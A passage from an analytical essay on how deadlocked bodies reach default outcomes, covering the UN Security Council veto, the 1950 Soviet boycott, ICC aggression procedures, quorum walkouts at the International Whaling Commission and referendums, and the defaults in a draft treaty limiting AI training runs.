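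This transfer is automatic but covers only the discussion. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), the rule does not override the veto. The prospect of a debate does not seem to deter vetoes either. Russia vetoed drafts on the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, on the Iran sanctions panel in September and on Western Sahara in October, and the Assembly held a debate each time.

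In the third case, the debate came too late to affect the outcome. The UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco mostly controls and an independence movement claims, had a mandate until 31 October. On 30 October, the United States proposed a text that made autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only basis for a settlement. It won 11 votes, with three abstentions, but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed extending the existing mandate for a year, and the United States vetoed that text. Arab News' *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* notes that the US veto was unnecessary because the Russian text got only three votes. The mandate lapsed, and by the time the Assembly met on 10 November, the UN was closing the 35-year-old mission.

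The 2022 rule does not keep an expiring mandate in force until the Assembly has met, so the mandate lapsed first under the Council's own rules. Gaston argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly should go beyond debate and use its own powers to preserve functions such as monitoring the ceasefire. The Suez force is one precedent. Another is the Congo, where the Assembly reaffirmed a UN operation's mandate in 1960 when the Council was divided over it. But peacekeepers normally need the consent of whoever controls the territory, and Morocco welcomed the end of the mission.

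### The International Criminal Court and aggression

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for crimes that include aggression, which means planning or starting a use of force that manifestly violates the UN Charter. The crime covers only people who effectively control a state's political or military action. If the Court could investigate aggression only after the Security Council had found that a state committed it, each permanent member could use its veto to protect its own leaders and those of friendly states. The amendments that states adopted in Kampala, Uganda (ICC Review Conference, *The crime of aggression*, 2010) avoid this. Article 15 bis sets out a four-step procedure for situations that the Council has not referred to the Court.

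1. The Prosecutor finds a reasonable basis for an investigation and checks whether the Council has determined that the state committed aggression.
2. The Prosecutor notifies the UN Secretary-General.
3. If the Council has made such a determination, the investigation may proceed.
4. If it makes none within six months of the notification, the investigation may proceed once the Court's Pre-Trial Division has authorized it.

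According to an explanation published by Legal Tools, six judges take part in the authorization instead of the usual three, as a stronger check on the Prosecutor. The judges can authorize an investigation even if the Council's members agree that no aggression took place. The article itself does not specify what majority the six need. While the Prosecutor waits, the Court can still investigate other crimes in the same conflict, such as war crimes.

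Article 16 of the International Criminal Court's statute allows the UN Security Council to suspend an investigation for 12 months at a time. This requires a resolution, so a permanent member that wants to protect an accused leader has to persuade the other four not to veto it. The Iran snapback worked similarly. UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

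This protection against the veto has large gaps. Under Article 15 bis, the Court cannot try aggression committed by nationals of a state outside the statute, such as China, Russia or the United States, or on that state's territory. A member state can also opt out by filing a declaration. ICC Forum describes a dispute over members that have neither opted out nor ratified the amendments. On the wide reading, the Court can try their nationals for attacking a state that has ratified, while the narrow reading exempts them. Only a Council referral could bring Russia's leaders before the Court for aggression, and Russia would veto that. Opinio Juris' *A Historic Chance Missed* (2025) attributes the need for a separate tribunal for aggression against Ukraine to these limits.

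The six-month rule is untested. By July 2025, 49 of the Court's 125 members had ratified the amendments and the Court had conducted no investigation into aggression, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Members disagreed that month about widening the Court's jurisdiction, and the ICC Assembly of States Parties postponed the proposal to a special session in 2029. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) reports that the United States extended its sanctions to the whole institution in October 2026, so the Court may also be less able to handle decisions passed to it by 2029.

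### What a transfer gains and what it costs

| Procedure | Trigger | Who decides next | What applies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU health measures | No qualified majority for or against | The appeal committee by the same majority, then the Commission | The existing approval, until it expires |
| Uniting for Peace | Disagreement among the permanent members, and a request | The General Assembly, which can recommend by two-thirds of those voting | Existing Council decisions, until they expire |
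| The 2022 veto rule | Any veto | Nobody, as the Assembly need only debate | Existing Council decisions, until they expire |
| Aggression, Article 15 bis | No determination by the Council within six months | The ICC's Pre-Trial Division | No investigation of aggression |

The main benefit of passing a deadlocked decision to another body is that a member can no longer win simply by preventing a decision. Only the EU procedure has reliably produced binding decisions, because it ends with an institution that can act alone. The appeal committee by itself adds little on divisive subjects, since the same governments vote under the same rule. A transfer is more likely to change the result if the second body has different members, needs a smaller majority or has new information.

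Passing a deadlocked decision to another body also changes what members gain by blocking. In the imagined council, neither the nine supporters of a halt nor the seven opponents have the 14 votes that an EU-style rule would require to approve or reject it. If the question then went to a panel of scientists, the side that expected the panel's support would have good reason to keep the council deadlocked. The choice of receiving body may therefore decide the outcome before anyone votes, and governments would fight over it as hard as they fight over WTO appointments.

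The delay can be short. The two glyphosate votes were 34 days apart, and the old approval remained in force between them. A 34-day delay would have been too long for the mission in Western Sahara, whose mandate had one day left. Six months is a long delay in a war, but it matters less to a criminal investigation, which can still establish who ordered an invasion after it has happened.

The drawback most specific to a transfer is that governments can let a decision pass to another body to avoid blame. In 2017 the European Commission complained that abstentions and absences were preventing majorities and leaving it to decide. A minister who abstains on glyphosate can keep it available to farmers without voting for it. Some abstentions have better reasons. France wanted a shorter renewal, and a coalition government may be unable to agree on a position. The Commission proposed letting the appeal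 committee's chair call another meeting, of ministers, after a deadlock, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)85* (2017). Ministers might find abstaining more embarrassing than officials do, but a further deadlock would still have left the decision to the Commission.

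## The Soviet absence from the Security Council in 1950

The Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council for more than six months in 1950, returning three months before the General Assembly adopted "Uniting for Peace". During the boycott, the Council called on the world to defend South Korea against North Korea, a Soviet ally. The Soviet Union could have vetoed that decision if it had been present.

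### From the walkout to the return

The Soviet Union began its boycott over who should represent China. Mao Zedong's communists had won the civil war and founded the People's Republic in October 1949, but the Nationalists, by then on Taiwan, still held China's permanent seat. United Nations records list two communications on the subject from the new government in Beijing, the second dated 8 January 1950.

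Two days later the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, proposed that the Council exclude the Nationalists. Tsiang Tingfu, the Nationalist delegate and the Council's president that month, ruled that members would consider the proposal at a later meeting. They upheld his ruling by eight votes to two, with India abstaining, according to the UN Security Council's *Question of the Representation of China* (1950). Malik walked out. Time magazine reported that he called the session "not a meeting, but a parody of a meeting". He returned on 13 January, lost the vote on his proposal by six to three with two abstentions, and left again. He said that he would take no part in the Council's work while Tsiang sat there, and that his government would not consider any decision legal if Tsiang had participated in it.

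North Korea attacked the South on 25 June. The Council met the same day and adopted three resolutions within two weeks. The UN Security Council's *82 (1950). Resolution of 25 June 1950* (1950) records the votes on the first two, and the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1950* records the vote on the third.

| Resolution | What it did | For | Against | Other members present |
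|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82, 25 June | Found a breach of the peace and called on North Korea to withdraw | 9 | 0 | Yugoslavia abstained |
| 83, 27 June | Recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack | 7 | 1 (Yugoslavia) | Egypt and India did not take part in the vote |
| 84, 7 July | Recommended that states put their forces under American command | 7 | 0 | Three abstained |

The presidency rotates every month, and Malik took the chair on 1 August, when the Soviet Union's turn came. He ruled that the Nationalist delegate could not participate. Members rejected the ruling by eight votes to three, according to a United Nations summary. This time Malik stayed, and on 6 September he vetoed a draft on Korea that had nine votes in favour, two more than resolution 83 had received. He vetoed another on 30 November.

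### Seven votes and no quorum

The Security Council had no separate quorum rule in 1950, although a common explanation for the failure of the Soviet boycott is that the ten remaining members still made a quorum. The Council had 11 members, and Article 27 of the UN Charter required seven votes in favour of any decision. So at least seven members had to attend, and if only seven did, they all had to agree. If the rule had instead been a quorum of seven and a simple majority of those voting, four votes could have been enough.

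The seven-vote rule served a similar purpose to a quorum. *The Effect of Abstention From Voting*, a US State Department memorandum by Cohen from April 1946, explained that the rule was meant to prevent action by a "rump Council". It would have taken five absent members to stop all business, so one member could not do it alone.

A Council resolution could pass without the votes of four members, and the call for military help on 27 June passed without exactly four, those of Egypt, India, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. If one more member had withheld its vote, the resolution would have failed. The Soviet absence therefore had the same effect as a vote against by an ordinary member. The legal dispute was about whether it should also have had the effect of a veto.

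### The "concurring votes" of the permanent members

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter required seven votes on matters of substance, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In a cable of 29 June, the Soviet government argued that this meant all five permanent members, but that the Soviet Union had been absent on 27 June and China's true government had had no delegate there. It also did not count the vote of Tsiang, the Nationalist delegate, which left resolution 83 with only six votes.

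The objection that Tsiang had no right to vote did not depend on the Soviet absence. Without his vote, resolutions 83 and 84 each had only six of the seven votes needed, although resolution 82 still had eight. The other members answered that only the Council could decide who represented China. They had the better case on this point, because the Council had refused to exclude Tsiang in January.

Those who held that the Council could act without the Soviet Union relied mainly on the Council's treatment of abstentions. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a digest of the Council's voting practice, counts 64 apparently substantive decisions between 1946 and 1954 on which at least one permanent member abstained. All five permanent members had affirmed that an abstention was not a veto. A few elected members had doubts, for example when the Council recommended admitting Israel in March 1949 despite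 a permanent member's abstention, but nobody formally challenged the result.

McDougal and Gardner, in *The Veto and the Charter*, gave the fullest defence of the Korean resolutions in 1951. They reported that a permanent member had abstained on nearly four-fifths of the Council's substantive decisions before the boycott. The Soviet Union had started the practice of abstaining. If every decision needed a positive vote from all five permanent members, most of the Council's work would have been invalid.

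The wording of the UN Charter gave McDougal and Gardner less support. The English text does not say "all" the permanent members, but they conceded that several other language versions do. They argued that the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had ignored abstentions even where its founding treaty required the agreement of "all" members represented at a meeting. In 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union under a clause that required all the other members of the League's Council to concur. Four of them abstained and two were absent, but the Soviet Union did not challenge the vote.

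The drafting history was inconclusive. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, El Salvador asked whether an abstention would count as a veto but received no answer. Canada proposed that the Council decide by two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which might have settled the question. The Soviet delegate thought the change would cause difficulties, and Canada withdrew the proposal.

### Why absence is the harder case

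A permanent member that abstains is present and could vote no, so the others can reasonably infer that it is willing to let the decision pass, even if it dislikes the text. They could not infer this from the Soviet Union's absence, because Malik had announced in January that his government would treat the Council's decisions as illegal.

The legal scholar Leo Gross made this distinction in the article McDougal and Gardner were answering. He called abstention "consent in disguise" and argued that nobody could attribute consent to an absent government that had publicly ruled it out. McDougal and Gardner objected that a state may abstain from a resolution it strongly opposes, to avoid the blame for blocking it. A state may also stay away for reasons unrelated to the resolution under discussion. The Soviet Union had left over China's seat, and they doubted that it opposed everything the Council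 did in the following months.

This weakens Gross's distinction, but the precedents for absence were still much fewer and weaker. In March 1946 the Soviet Union walked out while the Council was discussing Iran, and the other members continued without it. The British delegate saw no real difference between absence and abstention, but some members defended the decisions as procedural and therefore exempt from the veto. The only other case before 1950 came in 1948, when a Ukrainian delegate missed a meeting. The president counted him as abstaining, but Ukraine was an elected member and had no veto.

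The reasoning predated the Korean War. Cohen had concluded in a memorandum written less than two weeks after the Soviet walkout over Iran that a permanent member "must be present and register its nonconcurrence". Otherwise, he argued, a permanent member could withdraw and stop the Council's proceedings until it chose to return.

Defenders of the resolutions also cited Article 28, which requires the Council to be able to function continuously and each member to be represented at all times at the UN's seat. The American diplomat Philip Jessup argued that the Soviet Union had broken this obligation and could not block decisions by doing so. The Soviet Union could have replied that its diplomats never left New York, and that being represented at the UN's seat does not require attending every meeting. Article 28 is evidence that the founders did not want one member to be able to shut down the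 Council, but it contains no provision that a state loses its veto by violating it.

McDougal and Gardner were advocates, and wrote openly that too much was at stake in the war to leave its legality in doubt, but their practical argument is strong. If absence were a veto, a permanent member could block every substantive decision without explaining its opposition to any of them. Requiring it to attend is a small burden, since it can fully protect its interests with a single negative vote.

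### What the International Court settled in 1971

In 1970, the Security Council asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained in the vote on it. The court rejected this objection in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). It found that the Council had "consistently and uniformly" taken the view that voluntary abstention did not prevent a resolution from passing, and that UN members generally accepted this.

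The Court's discussion of the objection does not mention absence, and both sides of the 1950 dispute could find support in it. The judges noted that a permanent member can block a resolution by voting against it, and an absent member that could have attended had the same option. They also presumed that a resolution is valid if the Council adopts it under its rules and its president declares it adopted. But they reasoned that an abstaining member "does not signify its objection", whereas the Soviet Union had objected in advance. They also relied mainly on a long and uniform practice regarding abstention, and hardly any such practice exists for absence.

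States could have clarified the phrase about concurring votes when they enlarged the Council, but they left it unchanged. The amendments, which United Nations records date to August 1965, raised the Council's membership from 11 to 15 and the votes required from seven to nine.

### Why the Soviet Union stayed away

Klement Gottwald, the communist president of Czechoslovakia, wanted to know why the Soviet Union had not used its veto. Stalin (1950), in *Letter from Filipov [Stalin] to Soviet Ambassador in Prague*, replied on 27 August with four reasons. He had wanted to show solidarity with the new China, to expose the foolishness of American policy towards it, to make the Council's decisions illegitimate by ensuring that two great powers were absent, and to leave the Americans free to commit more follies. He claimed to have achieved all four aims. He said the United States was now wasting its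 prestige in Korea and paying less attention to Europe, and that a war with China would exhaust it further.

The historian Kim Donggil largely accepts Stalin's explanation. In the Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War*, he argues that Stalin wanted the Americans to become entangled in Korea and kept the Soviet delegate away so that the Council would authorize their intervention. Kim points out that North Korea was still winning when Stalin wrote, so Stalin had little need to make excuses for a failure.

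William Stueck, another historian of the war, reads the letter as an attempt to reassure a nervous ally. In April 1950 Stalin had told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, that American intervention was unlikely, and had insisted on a quick victory, which would be odd if he hoped to trap the United States in a long war. By late August the Americans had also begun a general military buildup, which Stalin probably did not want. Stueck adds that in June Stalin alone had decided against returning to the Council, contrary to the advice of his top aides, so he had a personal reason to defend the decision afterwards.

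*Stalin's Korean U-Turn* (Kim, 2011) dates Stalin's agreement to an invasion to the end of January 1950. Malik had walked out more than two weeks earlier, so the boycott probably did not begin as part of a plan for the war. At most, the letter could show that such a plan kept the Soviet Union from returning in June.

Stalin seems to have known what the Council was doing. A Soviet copy of resolution 82, published by the Wilson Center (1950), has his name on the distribution list and a translation date of 26 June, the day before the vote on military help. He may have judged that going back to sit beside the Nationalists would humiliate China, or, as Stueck suggests, that a confrontation in the Council would increase the danger of war with the United States. Solidarity with China is the best-documented motive for the walkout. The evidence does not settle whether the continued absence in June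 was a trap or a mistake that Stalin later presented as a trap.

### How permanent members have behaved since

Stalin told Gottwald that the Soviet Union might leave the Council again if necessary, but no permanent member has since tried to block the Council with a long boycott. Permanent members that want to stop a resolution attend and vote against it, as Russia did over the Iran sanctions panel in September 2026.

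Members can also distance themselves from a decision without blocking it. In the ten years after the People's Republic took over China's seat in 1971, its delegates declined to take part in 73 votes, which had the same effect on the outcome as abstaining. In 2020 the Council adopted a resolution with only one permanent member voting in favor and the other four abstaining.

### How the rule counts an empty chair

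On 27 June 1950, seven members voted in favour, one voted against, two were present but did not vote, and one was absent. The same split would have produced different results under other rules.

| Rule | Result | Effect of the Soviet absence |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes in favour and no permanent member against | Adopted | Removes a veto |
| Seven votes in favour, including all five permanent members | Not adopted | Same as a veto |
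| Two-thirds of all 11 members | Not adopted, one vote short | Same as an ordinary vote against |
| Two-thirds of the members present and voting | Adopted by 7 to 1 | None, as it would also have passed by 7 to 2 |

The Soviet Union gave up its veto by leaving, because the Council in practice did not treat a permanent member's absence as a veto. Under the Soviet reading of the Charter, it would have kept its veto and could have stayed away without losing anything. Boycotts can also succeed when enough members join to break a quorum, but the Council had no quorum requirement.

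An opponent's absence helps the other side most under WTO-style consensus, which only a member present at the meeting can block. Nobody voted against resolution 82, so the Council could probably have adopted it under that rule too. If Malik had been present, his objection alone would have prevented consensus.

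## Quorum rules and walkouts

In bodies with a quorum rule, members who expect to lose a vote can sometimes prevent it by leaving the room. The Soviet boycott of the Security Council in 1950 could not stop votes this way because the Council had no quorum rule.

A quorum is meant to stop a few members from deciding for everyone. The International Astronomical Union, a society of professional astronomers, voted in 2006 that Pluto was no longer a planet. Fewer than 500 of its roughly 10,000 members took part in the vote, which came at the end of a long meeting, when most participants had gone home. The union had no quorum rule, so the decision stood despite complaints.

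A quorum does not guarantee broad support. At the test ban treaty's conference, a quorum is a majority of the parties, according to the CTBTO, and two-thirds of those voting can settle a contested matter. With 100 parties, 51 would have to attend, and 34 of them could decide for all 100. If some of the 51 abstained, even fewer could decide.

### What a quorum counts

Quorum rules may count the members present when a session opens, the members present at the vote, or the votes cast. The UN General Assembly uses the first two. Its president can open a debate with a third of the members present, but a majority must be present for any decision. The lower threshold for debate saves time, since presiding officers used to wait for enough delegates to arrive.

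Quorums are also calculated from different totals. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, a quorum is half of the parties that have sent delegations to the meeting, so a government that sends no one doesn't make the quorum harder to reach. Delegates at the meeting still have to be in the room, and a CITES committee once suspended its session for nine minutes because too few were present.

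The International Whaling Commission counts votes cast when its members vote by post between meetings, but a majority of members must vote. When the Commission has 88 members, a ballot with 44 replies is invalid even if all 44 agree.

### When walking out beats voting no

Suppose the imagined council of 21 has nine members who support a halt, seven who oppose it and five who stay silent. It decides by a simple majority of those voting and needs 15 members in the room for a quorum. If the seven opponents stay, they lose by 9 to 7. If they leave, only 14 members remain, so the council cannot decide and training continues.

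More generally, let s be the number of supporters, o the number of opponents, a the number of members who attend without taking a side, and k the quorum. Under a simple majority, the opponents do better by leaving if they prefer the default outcome, they would lose the vote (s > o), and the others cannot make a quorum without them (s + a < k). If a halt stood until the council lifted it, the halt's supporters would be the ones with a reason to walk out.

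If m members are present and the quorum is k, m − k + 1 of them must leave to break it. With all 21 present, all seven opponents have to leave. If one stays, the council still has its quorum of 15 and passes the halt by 9 to 1. But if four of the silent members are absent from the start, 17 are present and any three opponents can break the quorum. Poor attendance makes walkouts easier, even when the absent members have no view on the proposal.

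The way the rule counts members changes what the seven opponents have to do.

| What the quorum of 15 counts | How the opponents can prevent a decision |
|---|---|
| Members present when the session opens | All seven stay away from the opening |
| Members present at the vote | All seven leave before the vote |
| Votes cast | Any two of them stay in their seats and do not vote |

In the last case, nine votes for and seven against make 16, so the opponents need to withhold only two votes to break the quorum. A vote against the halt then helps it pass, because votes against count towards the quorum.

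A failed walkout leaves these opponents no worse off under a simple majority, because they would have lost the vote anyway. But walking out can be a bad mistake when the council needs a qualified majority of those voting. If a halt needs two-thirds, nine votes out of 16 are too few, so the opponents win by staying. If they leave and the quorum turns out to be 14 instead of 15, the halt passes by 9 to 0.

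Members gain nothing by walking out of the test ban treaty's Executive Council. Even procedural decisions there need a majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

### The whaling walkouts of 2011 and 2022

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has banned commercial whaling since the 1980s, and several South American governments have tried for more than two decades to add a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. A sanctuary needs a three-quarters majority of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. The IWC's rules define a quorum as "attendance by a majority of the members", but do not specify whether members must attend the meeting or be in the room for the vote.

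At the International Whaling Commission's (IWC) 2011 meeting in Jersey, 14 Latin American countries insisted on a decision about the sanctuary on the final day, by a vote if necessary, as the BBC's *Whaling* describes. Twenty-one governments opposed to the plan left the room. Only 59 of the 89 members had come to Jersey, so fewer than 40 remained, short of the 45 needed for a quorum. The chair ruled that the IWC could not vote.

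A year later, a majority supported a clearer rule. It would have required a majority of members to be in the room, and the chair would have announced before each vote whether there was a quorum. Anyone who left after the announcement would still have counted toward the quorum. The IWC can change its rules of procedure by simple majority, but it sought consensus, did not reach it, and kept the old wording.

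The same thing happened in Slovenia in 2022. Sixteen governments stayed out of the room, or 17 according to the Australian Marine Conservation Society. The society says they had first asked for an assurance that the sanctuary would not come to a vote. Humane Society International names Antigua and Barbuda, Cambodia, Iceland, Kiribati, Laos, Morocco and St. Lucia among them. That left 42 of the 88 members in the room, three short of a quorum.

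Supporters of the sanctuary argued that "attendance" meant attendance at the meeting as a whole, so the missing governments still counted. Opponents said it meant being in the room. The United States agreed with the opponents on this point because it did not think a minority of members should take such decisions. After a heated debate, the chair ruled that there was no quorum.

It is not obvious why the opponents had to leave. Centro de Conservación Cetacea's *Twisted rules whalers gain* (2024), an account by a Chilean conservation group, claims that the sanctuary had enough votes in both years. But if all 16 absent governments had voted no in 2022, even 42 votes in favour would have been only 72 per cent of the total. In 2011, 21 votes against would have blocked the proposal even more easily.

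The group may be right if some of the absent governments had no vote. *Whales in the red n°3*, by the French environmental group Robin des Bois, counts 52 countries with the right to vote in Slovenia, but there were 42 governments in the room and 16 outside, or 58 in total. If the six without a vote were all opponents, the sanctuary could have won by 42 to 10. IWC members that fall behind on their dues normally lose their vote, but their absence can still help break a quorum.

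After the 2011 walkout, some members wanted to stop counting governments without voting rights towards the quorum. Japan objected that losing the right to vote is not the same as losing membership. Similarly, under the test ban treaty, a party that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote, but the quorum is still a majority of all the parties.

### Why opponents stayed for the vote in 2024

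The International Whaling Commission had agreed to settle the quorum question at its next meeting before taking any other decisions. At that meeting, in Lima in September 2024, members considered three changes to the rule but could not agree on any, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The acting chair, Nick Gales of Australia, then interpreted the existing rule to mean that a quorum at the start of a 90-minute session would hold until the session ended (International Whaling Commission, *CO2412 Recommendation 2024 by Consensus*, 2024).

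This time the opponents stayed for the vote, and the proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary fell one vote short. It got 40 votes in favour and 14 against, with three abstentions. The International Whaling Commission's *CO2415 Schedule Amendment 2024 by Agreed by vote* (2024) notes that it needed 41 in favour. Stanway's *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting* reports that Norway voted against it and Iceland abstained.

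If one of the 14 opponents had left while the quorum held, the sanctuary would have passed, because 40 votes out of 53 is more than three-quarters. Gales's ruling made leaving during a session useless, but the opponents also had enough votes to win by staying, so the Lima vote is weak evidence that the ruling prevents walkouts.

Members asked a working group to bring two options for the quorum rule to the following meeting, which ended in Hobart, Australia, on 2 October 2026. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that the sanctuary proposal failed again there. It fell four votes short, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger*. The article quotes Greenpeace as saying that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, had not come, but the proposal would have failed even with their votes.

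### Evidence from referendums

Walkouts from international bodies are too rare to study statistically, but many countries hold referendums that are valid only if enough people vote. Luís Aguiar-Conraria and Pedro Magalhães studied these participation quorums in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (2010). In their model, people who oppose a change and expect to be outvoted stay at home, so a rule meant to ensure high turnout lowers it. They tested this on all referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that then belonged to the EU, and found that a participation quorum increased abstention by more than ten percentage points.

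An effect of that size can change a result. Suppose that 30 per cent of the electorate would vote yes and 25 per cent no. Without a quorum, the proposal passes. With a quorum of half the electorate, it fails if opponents making up ten per cent of the electorate stay at home, because turnout drops from 55 to 45 per cent. Quorums may not cause all of the estimated difference, since countries choose their own rules and may differ in other ways that affect turnout.

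In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half the electorate votes. The country held five such referendums on 8 and 9 June 2025. Four concerned labour law, and the fifth would have cut the residence requirement for citizenship from ten years to five. Parties in the governing coalition encouraged people to abstain, and the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, went to a polling station but did not take the ballot papers. Turnout was about 30 per cent, so all five referendums were invalid.

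More than 85 per cent of those who voted, or about 26 per cent of the electorate, supported the labour proposals. If just enough opponents had turned out to bring participation to 50 per cent, the proposals would still have won by 26 to 24. About 65 per cent supported the citizenship proposal, and the same extra votes would have defeated it by about 30 to 20. Opponents could therefore avoid defeat on labour law by staying at home, but on citizenship they could also have won by voting.

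Nobody knows how many of the absent Italians opposed the proposal, because people also stay at home when they are busy or don't care. Busy or indifferent voters who stay at home help defeat the proposal without any effort by the campaign against it. Governments send delegations to meetings to take part, so an international body has fewer such absences.

Delegations can also coordinate far more easily than voters. A single voter has almost no effect on turnout and cannot know what millions of others will do, while seven delegations can count the seats, agree to leave together and check that nobody has stayed behind. Everybody can also see who left, and their governments have to deal with the other members afterwards. The ten-point effect is therefore no guide to how often delegations walk out, but the referendums do support the more general point that a quorum can discourage the participation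 it is meant to encourage.

### Remedies and how members get around them

Counting the quorum at the start of a session, as Gales did, stops members from breaking it by leaving once they see that they will lose, but they can still stay away from the beginning. Simmonds, in *Outrage at the meeting of the International Whaling Commission*, recalls that many seats in Slovenia were already empty as the session started and Iceland's delegate was on the way out. Gales's rule might not have saved that vote. He also promised to announce in advance which sessions would include decisions. This was fair to small delegations that cannot attend everything, but it also let potential boycotters know which sessions to miss.

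A lower quorum at a second meeting is harder to block by walking out. If the imagined council could meet again with a quorum of 11, the 14 remaining members could pass the halt by 9 to 0. To prevent this, the opponents would have to return or persuade four of the silent members to join the walkout. But the developer could continue training until the second meeting, unless a provisional halt applied. Supporters might also schedule that meeting for a date when they know others cannot come.

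The most direct remedy is to replace the quorum with a minimum number of yes votes. If 15 members attend and all vote, a simple majority is eight, so the council could drop the quorum and require at least eight votes in favour, and more in favour than against. The nine supporters would then win whether the seven opponents stayed or left, and a small group still could not decide for everyone. The equivalent minimum for the whaling sanctuary would be 34 votes, three-quarters of a quorum of 45. The sanctuary would have passed in Slovenia if 34 of the 42 governments in the room had been able and willing to vote for it.

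The minimum has to stay low for this to work. If it were 14 in the council, the five silent members could again defeat a halt by doing nothing. Even at eight, a halt could fail because two supporters' flights were cancelled. That seems a smaller risk than letting seven opponents prevent the vote, since supporters have every reason to arrive on time.

The council could instead treat an unexcused absence as an abstention, so that the missing member counts towards the quorum but not in the vote. Someone would then have to decide which excuses are valid. In 2024 the IWC's chair, Amadou Telivel Diallo of Guinea, missed the Lima meeting because he could not get a visa, and delegates from other developing countries had similar trouble. Antigua and Barbuda complained that this had left the meeting unbalanced. A rule that counted governments in this position as abstaining would let the others decide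 without them, and a host country could influence the result by issuing visas slowly.

Remote voting would help delegates who have visa problems or whose governments cannot afford the journey. It should also make walkouts harder, because the more members take part, the more must leave to break the quorum. If all 88 IWC members had attended in 2022, 44 would have had to leave, instead of 14. But a government can refuse to log in as easily as it can leave a room, and may claim that its connection failed. An AI council would face a further difficulty because its members might need to examine confidential test results that a developer would not want to send to 21 capitals.

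## Default outcomes in AI treaty proposals, AI law and company rules

As of December 2026, no international body is responsible for ordering developers to stop training an AI system. The UN Security Council could in theory declare a training run a threat to the peace and demand that a state end it. But the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, could each veto that demand. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither can bind governments.

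In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting he said the leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

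None of these agreements limits training, so rules on what happens when governments disagree about halting it exist only in proposals. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that in Shenzhen Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it.

### A draft treaty with opposite defaults

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy, and a Coalition Technical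 Body under a Director-General would do the daily work.

The draft limits training by the number of computing operations (FLOP) it uses. States must ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, while smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which were common in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Some models near the state of the art in August 2025 were trained with more operations than the upper limit allows, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24.

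Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Counting operations avoids much of the disagreement that the imagined council faces over a halt finding, because a planned training run either exceeds 10^24 operations or doesn't. The draft still leaves many decisions to people, and what happens if they don't decide varies by clause.

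| Question | If nobody decides | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| May a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations start? | No | Written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector |
| Must a monitored run stop because it shows worrying capabilities? | No | An order from the technical body that neither Council member vetoes |
| May a run that a state discovered above the thresholds resume? | No | Approval from the technical body that neither Council member vetoes |
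| Does an emergency change outlast 30 days? | No | Approval by the Executive Council |
| Does the treaty itself change? | No | Consensus in the Executive Council |

A "no" stops training in the first and third rows but lets it continue in the second. In the fourth row, it usually favours the developer, because emergency changes are meant for cases where inaction poses a security risk. In the last row, it keeps the ban in place, because the treaty has no end date and relaxing the ban would take an amendment or a change to the thresholds.

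The rule in the first row gives each of the two powers a veto over medium-sized runs everywhere. If Brazil has joined the treaty and a laboratory there wants to train a model with 10^23 operations, US and Chinese inspectors must both sign before training can begin. The draft sets no deadline for signing, so either government can block the run without formally refusing it. Brazil could take the dispute to the Executive Council, but the Council's active decisions need consensus, so the government that withheld its signature could also block a ruling.

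The technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology, or give them a presumption of approval. But any Council member can veto these exemptions, and the draft doesn't specify whether the two inspectors would still have to sign when approval is presumed.

Once a run has started, the default reverses, and the run continues unless the technical body orders a pause. It can do so if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts until it considers the run safe. This is the draft's closest equivalent to a halt finding, and it requires a judgement about capabilities that the operation count was supposed to avoid. The inspectors can withhold approval before a run starts, but the draft gives them no clear power to withdraw it later.

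The test ban treaty also makes an inspection harder to start than to continue, but in that case the inspectors' first findings justify the easier rule for continuing. In a training run, evidence of danger is likely to emerge after the run has started, when the draft's default favours continuing. Scher and colleagues accept some risk in this range because models of that size, built with current algorithms, have so far seemed harmless. They also want to restrict research that would make training more efficient, because otherwise the same number of operations would produce a more capable model each year.

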